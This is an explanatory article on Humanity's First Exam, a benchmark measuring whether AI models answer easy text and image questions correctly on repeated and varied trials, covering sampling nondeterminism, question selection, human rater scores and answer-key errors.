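# How Humanity's First Exam measures the consistency of AI models' answers

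## What the exam is and why a model's answers vary

Humanity's First Exam tests whether AI models answer easy questions correctly every time. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The answer is green; yellow; white; blue; blue. A person needs only to read the sign and tell colors apart, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report that models from several companies get it wrong. Their technical paper, *Humanity's First Exam*, introduced the test. They contrast such errors with AI's recent work in research mathematics, which includes formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

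Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, launched Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science contests and AI leaderboards. The exam has 544 questions covering 20 basic abilities, including counting objects, identifying colors, simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. Of the 544 questions, 316 include images and 228 are text only. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), DeepMind published 112 of the questions and keeps 432 private. A companion contest, open until 15 December, offers $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise to people who find everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The exam's name is a play on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 academic questions at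 the edge of expert knowledge.

Kelly and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can do an easy thing every time, both when someone repeats the question and when someone changes it slightly, whereas most AI tests measure whether a model can do something at all. A model earns credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

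A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to follow a given piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models with further training in answering questions, and the current ones accept images as well as text. A prompt is whatever a person gives the model to respond to. In this exam, each prompt is one question, with or without a picture. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with known answers, used to compare models on equal terms.

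A trial, which Kelly and colleagues call a rollout, is one fresh attempt by a model at one prompt. The model sees only the prompt and has no record of its earlier attempts, so it may well produce a different answer, whereas a person who hears the same question four times in a row remembers the first answer and repeats it.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model's answers to the same question usually vary because chance affects every step. For each position in an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next position.

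Another of the exam's public questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The correct answer is 4. If a model gave "4" a probability of 90% and "5" a probability of 10% (these numbers are invented), it would be wrong in about one trial in ten, even though nothing about the model had changed between trials. Anyone who tried the question once would most likely conclude that the model can count mugs.

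Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is randomly sampled too. A mistake sampled early on, such as calling a steaming mug steamless, can carry through to the final count.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature does not in itself make answers more accurate. If the model in the example gave "5" a probability of 55% and "4" a probability of 45%, random drawing would produce the right answer, "4", in nearly half the trials, while temperature 0 would produce "5" every time.

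A model usually doesn't repeat itself exactly even at temperature 0, although in theory it should. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. His explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a series of additions can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. He added up eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

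That shows how results could differ, but not why a computer would add the same numbers in different orders on different occasions. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, split their work among many cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Evidence from He counts against the popular explanation that this makes the order of the additions unpredictable too. Multiplying the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit, and the computation by which a language model produces a token contains no step that depends on which core finishes first.

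A server handles requests from many users together in batches, whose size varies with traffic. The software divides its long sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions and hence the rounding. The same prompt sent at a quiet moment and again at a busy one may therefore produce very slightly different probabilities. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, it can change which one the model chooses, and all the text that follows then builds on a different word.

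To see how often this happens, He ran Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, 1,000 times at temperature 0, asking it to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token they split: 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the split shows how a single near-tie between tokens can change the rest of a text.

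He then replaced the operations responsible with versions that add in a fixed order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Other engineers have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models.

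*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs, like batch size, change a model's responses. The effect is worst in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of thought and sometimes a different answer. For most people using a chatbot, the deliberate random drawing probably causes much more variation than these rounding differences. The rounding results matter mainly because they show that setting the temperature to 0 does not even guarantee that a model will repeat itself.

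A model might also count the mugs correctly and then fail on a close variant of the same question. This has a different cause, because the variant is a different input and the model would compute different probabilities for it even on a perfectly repeatable server. The exam includes both repeats and variants, and a model can fail on either.

### The same answer, the right answer and a working service

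People call an AI model "reliable" in at least three senses: it gives the same answer each time, it gives the correct answer each time, or the service stays online. Kelly and colleagues mean correct answers each time, and they explicitly exclude the stability of the service. They use only tasks with a single question and a single reply, so that a score reflects the model and not the search engines, code tools or other software around it.

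Sameness and correctness are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use the word "consistency" for both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines the "outcome consistency" of agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, as whether they consistently succeed or consistently fail when they repeat a task. An agent that failed on every attempt would be perfectly consistent by that definition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses consistency to cover both whether repeated runs reach the same outcome and how often all of them succeed. A model that is wrong in the same way every time does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

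On the mug question, a model that answers 5 in all four trials is as consistent as one that always gives the correct answer, 4, but Humanity's First Exam fails the model that answers 5. It also fails a model that answers 4, 4, 5 and 4, even though that model is right three times in four and clearly has some ability to count mugs. He's repair to the server would not be enough on its own to make a model pass, because repeatable software makes wrong answers repeatable too.

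In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a small model that shows what happens inside a model when it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. The task was the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia had a conventional algorithm solve a million randomly scrambled boards, then trained the model, which is the same type as ChatGPT's, to imitate the solutions move by move. On 3,000 new boards, it reproduced the algorithm's exact moves 2,996 times and solved two more with different moves.

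Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move away from solved. The model made a few pointless moves, tried to shift a tile that could not move, and lost. It lost the same way on a board that was already solved. The model had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Since Bhatia always played the most probable move, rerunning the puzzle would have produced the same loss, and even drawing moves at random according to their probabilities would have avoided it only occasionally.

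The cause was the training data, because random scrambling almost never produces an easy board. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training puzzles probably contained none. The model had learned to imitate solutions to badly scrambled boards, and a nearly finished board was unlike anything in its training.

### Ceiling and floor

Kelly and colleagues frame the exam as a contrast between a model's capability ceiling, the hardest work it can do, and its reliability floor, how dependably it does easy work. Most benchmarks measure the ceiling. They record accuracy on single attempts, or whether at least one of several attempts succeeds, and they use more specialized tasks as models improve. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a high floor, because the tasks that are hard for a model aren't always the ones that are hard for a person. Researchers call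 the boundary of AI ability a "jagged frontier" because it includes some very hard tasks and excludes some trivial ones. Kaggle's announcement of the exam, as Rojas notes, used the related phrase "jagged intelligence". Kelly and colleagues argue that the failures on easy tasks are a byproduct of how people design evaluations. This convincingly explains why standard scores hide the failures but is less convincing about why they happen, although developers do tend to improve what they measure. In Bhatia's puzzle, the gap came from the training examples, with no benchmark involved, though it is hard to know how far results from a toy model trained only on sliding tiles apply to a model trained on much of the internet.

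Measuring the floor of a model's performance helps people decide where to use it. Kelly and colleagues point out that when a model succeeds on many attempts but not all, or handles one task but fails a nearly identical one, users can't be sure what work to give it. For work that is automated, urgent or where errors have serious consequences, people need high confidence that the model will finish without a failure, and an average score doesn't give them that confidence. A few earlier benchmarks measured consistency over repeated runs, and a few others measured it across altered versions of a question, but Kelly and colleagues know of none that measured both together on basic tasks in text and images.

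## How the questions were chosen

When a company releases a leading AI model, people post examples of it failing at something trivial. To create Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared posts of this kind from X and Reddit. The mistakes fell into five broad areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints (such as avoiding a certain word), and false-premise questions, which assume something untrue, such as "Which of a snake's legs is the longest?" The researchers left out botched drawings because they wanted text answers that are plainly right or wrong.

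Humanity's First Exam next assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of AI failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. The five areas proved too coarse, because a single prompt often drew on several skills and a wrong answer didn't reveal which one was missing. The paper then labeled each pilot prompt with the abilities it called for and grouped similar abilities together, ending up with 23 narrow ones. "Algorithmic and symbolic execution", for instance, means manipulating symbols strictly by rule, regardless of what they mean. "Commonsense and physical reasoning" covers knowledge such as how gravity works and the fact that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

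Humanity's First Exam uses new questions, called seed prompts, each of which has three variants. Reusing questions that models famously got wrong would have made a poor test, because once a mistake spreads online, the question and its correct answer end up in the text that later models learn from. A model can then get that question right without having acquired the skill it tests.

A seed had to meet three requirements. It had to test a single ability. At least one of the five AI models in the calibration panel had to get it wrong at least once in four trials. Reviewers also had to mark it "yes" on three tags, Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value. Across the 23 abilities, 321 seeds met all three requirements.

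The finished exam has 136 families with one seed each, so 185 of the 321 seeds were dropped. Some were probably removed because more than one of four human raters got them wrong, since Faisal reports that at least three raters correctly answered each seed in the final set. Others may have been hard to turn into three good variants. The number of abilities also fell from 23 to 20. One of those dropped was structural analogical reasoning (questions of the form "A is to B as C is to D").

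Some of the remaining abilities have many more question families than others. Constraint satisfaction (following strict formatting rules or prohibitions) has 13, algorithmic and symbolic execution has eight, commonsense and physical reasoning has four, general arithmetic has three, and causal and counterfactual reasoning has two. Arithmetic may have so few because models in mid-2026 seldom got simple sums wrong, so few sums would have met the requirement of a failure. More than half of the families include images, almost certainly a larger share than in everyday chatbot use. The overall score therefore averages results from an unusual mix of tasks.

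### One skill and three tags

The single-skill rule is meant to ensure that a wrong answer shows which skill failed. The exam's published examples follow the rule rather loosely. Kelly and colleagues file the neon sign question under color identification, but a model must also read the words, find the third letter of each, and list the colors in order, separated by semicolons. A model that identifies every color correctly but picks the second letter of one word fails the question. The mug question is filed under object counting, but it also requires noticing steam and deciding which mugs are at the front. Few questions about a realistic picture could isolate one skill completely, so each label is best read as naming the main skill a question needs.

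Kelly and colleagues call the three tags "virality criteria". Simplicity means that both the task and the model's mistake are easy to explain. Relatability means that people can easily solve the question using common sense or perception, without special knowledge. Shock Value means that a leading model's failure looks absurd given what people believe the model can do.

The mug question meets all three criteria. The task and the mistake ("it counted five") each take one sentence to explain. Anyone who has seen a hot drink can answer it. People are also likely to post about a program that helps mathematicians with research but can't count four mugs.

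The tags exclude questions like one from *Humanity's Last Exam* that asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail. It clearly fails Relatability, because hardly anyone outside the field could solve it, and Shock Value, because nobody would be shocked to see a chatbot get it wrong. It probably fails Simplicity as well. The answer is a single number, so a wrong answer would be easy to describe, but explaining the task would take a short anatomy lesson.

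Those two examples are far apart, but the tags would probably agree on most questions, since anything people can solve easily is usually easy to explain too. Shock Value can still affect which questions are chosen. Suppose a question showed two similar shades of beige and asked which was darker. Most people could answer it and anyone could explain it, but few would find a wrong answer absurd. Dull mistakes like that one are less likely to get into the exam, although they may matter just as much to users. A chatbot that drops one item from a long shopping list has failed at an easy task, but few people would bother to post about it. The tag also depends on what the reviewers find absurd and on AI's reputation at the time, which has been changing quickly.

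### Choosing questions that models fail

The calibration panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. In May and June 2026, each model tried each candidate seed four times, giving 20 answers per seed. If all 20 were correct, Kelly and colleagues considered the question saturated and discarded it.

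*Humanity's Last Exam* used a similar filter to find very difficult questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The questions typically required graduate-level expertise or very specific knowledge. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on four AI models, or six if the question had no image. Every model had to fail, except that one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and expert reviewers and the organizers cut these to 2,500. *Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that the low scores that followed were "partially by design".

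The filter for Humanity's First Exam is much less strict than the one for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Suppose every model gets a question wrong 5% of the time, and the models' errors are independent. The chance that four models all miss it on one attempt each is about six in a million, so it would almost certainly have been excluded from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its chance of getting past the panel of Humanity's First Exam is 64%. The First Exam can therefore include many questions that models usually get right but occasionally get wrong.

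The 64% assumes that each panel model errs at the same rate, *e*. The chance that all 20 trials are correct is then (1 − *e*)^20, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^20. If only one model on the panel ever errs, only its four trials can produce an error, and the chance is 1 − (1 − *e*)^4.

| Error rate *e* | Chance of passing the filter if all five models err at this rate | Chance if only one model does |
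|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 18% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | 19% |
| 20% | 99% | 59% |

Real models are neither independent nor equally good. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model and presumably made more mistakes than the others, so some seeds may have been included only because of its mistakes. A question that it missed one time in five and the other four models never missed would have passed the filter more than half the time.

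Some questions also pass by a fluke. If models get a question wrong once in a thousand trials, there is still a 2% chance that one of them will get it wrong during selection, and a large pool of such questions would supply a fair number of seeds. These do little harm, because the exam scores models on fresh trials, in which they would nearly always be right. *Humanity's Last Exam* had the opposite kind of fluke. OpenAI's o1 was on the panel of models that the questions had to stump, yet it scored 8.0% on the finished exam. The organizers attributed such scores to chance in the models' answers and chose to keep the questions.

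### What the filter does to the scores

Questions that entered the exam because a model failed them can't be used to estimate how often models fail easy questions in general. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 easy questions, models get each of 900 wrong once in a thousand trials and each of the other 100 wrong once in twenty. They would be right 99.4% of the time over the whole pool. The panel's filter would keep about 18 of the 900 and 64 of the 100, and on those 82 questions the same models would be right only 96.1% of the time. Their error rate would be nearly seven times as high as on the full pool.

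The objection is correct, and the best model's failure rate on an ordinary easy question is almost certainly much lower than one in thirteen. That figure is its failure rate on whole families, each of which requires 16 correct answers, and every family grew from a seed that at least one model had already failed. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misapplies the figure by telling people who use chatbots to check tax calculations that about "one in thirteen easy questions" still defeats the best model on repeated tries.

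To estimate that rate, one would at least need to know how many candidate seeds the panel answered perfectly. Easy questions that trip up models would be common if the 321 seeds came from 400 candidates, but rare if they came from 40,000. Even then, the estimate would only describe candidates written by people looking for weaknesses. The list of 23 abilities has a similar slant because it came partly from viral posts, which tend to show chatbots making mistakes. A fair estimate would need a random sample of the easy questions people actually ask, including those that models answer correctly.

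One defense of the filter is that saturated questions are nearly useless for telling models apart. An exam of 544 questions with four trials each yields 2,176 answers. If every question were saturated, a model that erred once in a thousand trials would make about two mistakes, and a model five times as reliable would most likely make none, a difference that could easily be luck. Scale AI made the same point about hard tests when it announced results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, saying that saturation makes a benchmark less useful for measuring further progress precisely. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of *Humanity's Last Exam* published in *Nature*, opens with the same concern and notes that models already scored above 90% on popular academic tests. This is a good reason to filter the questions if the aim is to rank models, but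 the scores still don't measure how often models fail at easy things.

The second defense is that the exam's most prominent results are for models that weren't on the panel. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are all newer than the five models tested on the seeds, so nobody picked a seed because one of these had failed it. But new models come from the same companies as the old ones and probably share much of their training data, so GPT-5.5's successor is more likely to fail a question that GPT-5.5 failed than a random easy question. The exam probably still exaggerates the newer models' error rates, though by less than it would for the panel.

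Results on *Humanity's Last Exam* suggest that this kind of filter goes out of date quickly. The best models answered about 8% of its questions correctly in early 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 38.3% a year later, according to QMUL, the London university where two of the exam's prize-winning contributors work. The seeds of Humanity's First Exam were about half a year old at launch, and Astra already answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try, according to Faisal.

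For some purposes, how the questions were chosen doesn't matter. One good example is enough to show that a leading model can fail at something people find trivial. A comparison between a model's average accuracy and its success over repeated trials also holds for the questions in the exam, though the gap might be much larger or smaller on other questions.

### Whether the panel tilts the ranking

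The makeup of the panel could also favor some companies over others. Two of the five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so each candidate seed got eight trials from Google, eight from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Models from the same company often share weaknesses. Suppose Google's models misread a certain style of clock one time in ten and no other company's models ever did. A question about that clock would have a 57% chance of passing the filter, compared with 34% if the weakness belonged to OpenAI's models instead. The exam therefore probably has more questions that elicit mistakes typical of Google and Anthropic models than mistakes typical of OpenAI's. A company with no model on the panel would benefit even more, since a question that only its models got wrong could not have qualified.

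The launch ranking is consistent with such a tilt. Rojas reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came first and second, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third. The ranking is also consistent with OpenAI's models being better at these tasks.

The scores limit how much of Astra's lead the panel could explain. On the exam's main measure, Faisal gives 92.4% for Astra, 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra therefore failed the equivalent of about ten of the 136 families. In the worst case, all ten came from weaknesses found only in OpenAI's models. A second OpenAI model on the panel would have given such questions eight trials instead of four, at most doubling their chance of passing the filter. The exam would then have about ten more families that Astra fails and the others pass. Astra's score would fall to about 86%, while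 Carbon's would rise to about 82% and Fable's to about 76%.

By that rough estimate, the panel can't explain Astra's lead over Carbon or Fable, but it could affect closer contests, perhaps the one between Astra and Neon. Kelly and colleagues could largely settle the question by publishing which panel models failed each seed, so that others could recompute the ranking with each company weighted equally. Any such bias works against Google, which built the exam, so it gives no reason to suspect that the company favored its own models.

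### The Kaggle competition

Newer models will eventually get most of the current questions right every time, so Google DeepMind is also using the Kaggle competition, which closes on 15 December, to collect new questions that today's models still get wrong. Rojas expects that winning entries that reveal new weaknesses will help shape future versions of the exam.

Rojas specifies that the $50,000 prize pool consists of merchandise, not cash. Faisal mentions only "$50,000 in prizes", which could be read as cash. *Humanity's Last Exam* had a prize pool ten times as large, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and it offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question made it into the exam. Its organizers needed specialists to write those questions, whereas almost anyone can write a question for *Humanity's First Exam*, such as one about coffee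 mugs.

The competition applies the same principle as the calibration panel, but to the models of late 2026. If DeepMind builds the next version of the exam from the winning entries, today's models will probably score lower on it than on the current one, because people will have chosen questions that these models do badly on. The lower scores would not mean that the models had become less reliable.

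## Whether the questions are easy for people

A model's failure on Humanity's First Exam is surprising only if people find the question easy. "Easy" can mean that a question needs no expertise, that most people get it right, or that people get it right every time. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Finding the price of the ball takes only school arithmetic, yet many educated adults answer 10 cents instead of 5. Nearly everyone can copy down a phone number correctly, but someone who did it a thousand times would probably make at least one mistake.

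Kelly and colleagues use the word in all three senses. They required each seed to be solvable without special knowledge. They describe the exam's tasks as ones "that a majority of humans can complete", and elsewhere as elementary tasks "where perfect consistency is expected". The design supports the first claim well, the second fairly well, and the third only a little. Rojas sets a different standard when he describes jagged intelligence as failing "a task that a child could complete". Many children could count the mugs, but a six-year-old who is still learning to read might struggle with the neon sign.

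A question is not necessarily easy just because most people can answer it. If only 51% can, it would not be absurd for a model to get it wrong. Whether these questions count as easy therefore depends on how far above half people score.

### What the human raters got right

Faisal reports that at least three of four independent human raters correctly answered each seed in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers four answers to each of the 136 seeds, the raters gave 494 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. No seed can have had more than one wrong answer, so 50 seeds, more than a third of the set, had one wrong answer each and the other 86 had none.

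This is good evidence that most people get most of the seeds right, but much weaker evidence about any particular seed, because four people are a small sample. The table shows how often a question would pass the check if each rater had the same chance of answering it correctly.

| Share of people who would answer correctly | Chance that at least three of four raters do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 48% |
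| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 95% |

A question that half of all people get wrong would pass the check almost a third of the time. The exam probably has few such questions, given the high average, but the check would not have caught all of them.

If the organizers used the check to remove seeds, the 90.8% is also somewhat too high, because they would have thrown out the seeds on which the raters did worst, including some on which the raters were merely unlucky. If every seed is equally hard and people answer correctly with probability *p*, the average score on the seeds that pass is (3 − 2*p*)/(4 − 3*p*), which is 90.8% when *p* is about 87%. A new group of raters would therefore score about 87% on the same seeds, and less if some seeds were much harder than others.

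Faisal's account leaves out who the raters were and how long they spent on each question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains why both matter. AI researchers often take human scores from whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. The paper cites a review of comparisons between people and models that found small or unrepresentative samples, different questions for the two groups, and no margins of error.

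If the 544 answers were independent, the margin of error on the 90.8% figure would be about 2.4 percentage points either way. But if the same four people answered every seed, the figure mostly describes those four, and the margin of error for people in general is far wider.

"A majority of humans" also doesn't specify which humans. Romero and colleagues want to measure AI against the whole world population, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language. By that standard, a question written in English would fail because most people can't read it. Kelly and colleagues presumably mean adults who can read the question and see the picture, which is a sensible group for this purpose but narrower than "humans".

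### Why the raters' score doesn't make people less reliable

The raters' 90.8% is seven points below the 97.8% that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored on single trials. This gap does not necessarily mean that people are less reliable than the best AI at tasks meant to expose its weaknesses.

That doesn't follow, partly because the two figures cover different questions. Astra's score is for all 544 prompts, while Faisal gives the human result only for the seeds, which are a quarter of the prompts. The variants could be easier or harder for people than the seeds.

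The raters' mistakes may also have come from haste. Someone answering a long list of trivial questions will eventually skip a mug or type the wrong color, and would often catch the mistake on a second look. One attempt isn't enough to tell whether a person was careless or can't do the task.

An average over several people can also hide large differences between them. If the same four raters answered every seed, one careless rater could have made all 50 mistakes and scored 63% while the other three scored 100%, or each of the four could have made about a dozen mistakes. The average would be the same in both cases.

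People's score under the exam's 16-answer rule could be very different from 90.8%. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being correct, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.908^16, or about 21%. That would put people near the bottom of the table of 18 models, where the lowest score was 18.6%.

People would almost certainly score above 21%, because mistakes tend to cluster on harder questions and among less careful people. The same calculation underestimates Astra's score, giving 70% when Astra scored 92.4%. If each person got every question in a family right or every one wrong, the human score would be 90.8%, just below Astra's. The rater check is therefore compatible with a human score anywhere from about 21% to 91%, which covers almost the whole range of the models' scores. Narrowing that range would require testing people under a comparable rule.

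Such a test would be awkward to run because people who see the same question four times in a row will mostly repeat their first answer, so the repeats would measure memory. Researchers could space the attempts weeks apart, but that would be slow and expensive. A simpler option is to give each person all four questions in a family once, and to score the models on one trial of each question. This would leave out the exam's repeated trials, but people and models would be doing the same task. If people made independent mistakes at the raters' rate, they would get all four questions right 68% of the time.

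Until someone runs a test like this, the third meaning of "easy" remains only an expectation about people. That expectation is reasonable for some questions, since hardly anyone who looked carefully at four steamless mugs would count five. It is less obviously reasonable for a question that requires someone to find the third letter of each of five words, name five colors and put semicolons between them.

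The missing human score matters a good deal for the claim that models do worse than people at simple things. It matters less for deciding whether to use a model, because a company that wants software to read labels without mistakes needs to know how often the software fails, whether or not a tired employee would fail more often.

### Whether people and models miss the same questions

Kelly and colleagues also set out to compare the models' errors with how difficult people find the questions. If models mostly get wrong the questions that people also get wrong, they seem to fail because the questions are hard. Users have more trouble guessing which tasks they can safely hand over when models fail on questions that people never miss.

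Earlier research found a good deal of overlap between the questions that people and AI systems get wrong. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2024), whose test collection is called ReliabilityBench, studied difficulty as people perceive it. They used simple tasks with many grades of difficulty, such as addition, which gets harder when there are more digits to carry, and anagrams, which usually get harder when they have more letters. According to Romero and colleagues, performance followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as difficulty increased. It stayed close to 100% for the easiest questions, dropped steeply in the middle and leveled off near zero. They take this as evidence that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions, provided that researchers find a good measure of difficulty.

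A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so even very easy questions should produce an occasional error. Humanity's First Exam focuses on the top of the curve, where the difference between 97% and 99.9% is hard to see on a graph but matters to anyone who relies on the answers.

The exam is poorly suited to testing whether people and models make mistakes on the same questions. A seed question was included only if at least one model failed it and at least three of four human raters answered it correctly. These requirements exclude questions that are trivial for both people and models, and probably those that are hard for both, so they favor questions on which the two disagree. The human scores also barely vary, because at most one of the four raters could miss a seed, so every seed scored either 75% or 100%. Even if the models' errors were unrelated to the raters' errors on these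 questions, the two could still be closely related on easy questions in general.

Romero and colleagues are trying to build scales that would allow a better comparison. They start with questions that many people have answered, including some from international school tests, and record the share who got each one right. A language model then estimates what share of the world population would get it right. They convert this estimate into a difficulty level on a logarithmic scale, where each level up divides the share of people who succeed by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, for example, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question.

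On these scales, current AI compares better with people on knowledge than on other abilities. That fits the idea of a jagged frontier, though the estimates depend on a language model's judgment of what people can do. The method also isn't yet very informative about this exam, because Romero and colleagues left out questions that need a picture, and more than half of the exam's prompts have one. The scales are also too coarse to separate a question that 90% of people get right from one that 99.9% do, since level 0 covers everything from universal success down to one person in ten.

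### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

A model can also be marked wrong for a correct answer if the answer key has an error. A few such errors hardly matter on a test where models score 60%, because real mistakes far outnumber them, but they matter a lot when scores are near 100%.

If five of the 544 keys were wrong (less than 1%) and each were in a different family, a model that never made a mistake would score 96.3%, because a single wrong key is enough to fail a whole family. Five wrong keys could account for half of the roughly ten families that GPT-6.2 Astra failed, but only about one in seven of the roughly 36 that Claude Fable 5.2 failed. Wrong keys would therefore make the best models look closer to the rest than they are, and would limit the score that any later model could reach by answering correctly.

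Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned existing benchmarks because it is otherwise hard to tell whether the last few errors on a nearly solved test come from the model or the test. Kelly and colleagues instead wrote new questions. These carry over no errors from older benchmarks, but outsiders have had little time to find errors in them.

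There is some evidence that the exam's answer keys are correct. Because the questions are easy, their answers are easy to check, and for every seed at least three of the four raters gave the answer in the key. If a key were wrong, at least three people would have had to make the same mistake independently. Faisal's account describes this check only for the 136 seeds, not for the other 408 prompts.

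The models' answers are evidence that the rest of the answer keys are correct. Kelly and colleagues report that each of the five best models scored 100% on the exam's lenient measure, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If solving a family means answering all four of its questions correctly, then all five models matched every key at least once. They would be unlikely to all match a wrong key, especially one that lists five colors, though a wrong count is a little easier to match by accident.

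Outsiders can check the 112 public prompts but not the 432 private ones, so some doubt would remain even if they found no errors. If five of the 544 answer keys were wrong and the public prompts were a random selection, there would be a 31% chance that all five belonged to private prompts. Keeping most prompts private is still probably worth it, to keep the answers out of training data.

Ambiguous questions are a bigger worry than wrong keys, because they can produce the same inconsistent answers as unreliability. The mug question is about mugs "in the forefront", and a picture might include a mug that some people would place at the front and others in the middle. A model that saw every mug perfectly could then answer 4 in some trials and 5 in others, depending on how it interpreted the word. It would match the key at least once, so the lenient measure would not show a problem, but it would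 still fail the family. Color questions have a similar problem, since people disagree about where blue ends and green begins.

Some of the raters' 50 apparent mistakes may have been reasonable answers to questions like these. Publishing the raters' answers alongside the models' would help show whether they were. For example, if a rater and several models all answered 5 to the mug question, the picture would be worth checking again.

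## How each question becomes a family of four

According to Faisal, the three variants of each seed in Humanity's First Exam change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. The mug question might have a family like the one below. The seed is real, but the three variants and both models' results are invented.

| Question | What changes | Model A, correct trials | Model B, correct trials |
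|---|---|---|---|
| How many mugs at the front have no steam? | Nothing (the seed) | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The same picture, with the question in other words | Wording | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A picture of soup bowls instead of mugs | Objects | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same mugs in a different arrangement | Layout | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Both models get 12 of 16 answers right, and both fail the family. Model A can handle every version but sometimes makes mistakes because chance affects its output. Model B never varies, but it can't do the task with soup bowls. Asking both models the mug question a hundred times would reveal A's mistakes but make B look flawless. Asking each of the four versions once would always reveal B's failure, but A would have a 32% chance of getting everything right.

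Model B's trouble with soup suggests that it relied on something particular to coffee mugs. Variants can also expose a memorized answer if they change the correct one. The bat-and-ball puzzle appears widely online, so a model may have learned just that the ball costs 5 cents. If the bat and ball cost $1.30 together instead of $1.10, the ball costs 15 cents, and a model that repeats the famous answer gets it wrong. Rewording the puzzle while keeping the prices might not reveal the memorization.

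### Separating chance from wording

Psychologists make the same distinction when they check a questionnaire. Test-retest reliability means that people get similar results when they take the same test again, and parallel-forms reliability means that different versions of the test agree. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured both in language models. They had each model choose between a sure number of game tokens and a 50% chance of winning 20, and found the sure amount at which it was indifferent between the two. They ran each choice 50 times, then tried 37 rewordings and 31 versions with an extra sentence that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a financial advisor would review the answer.

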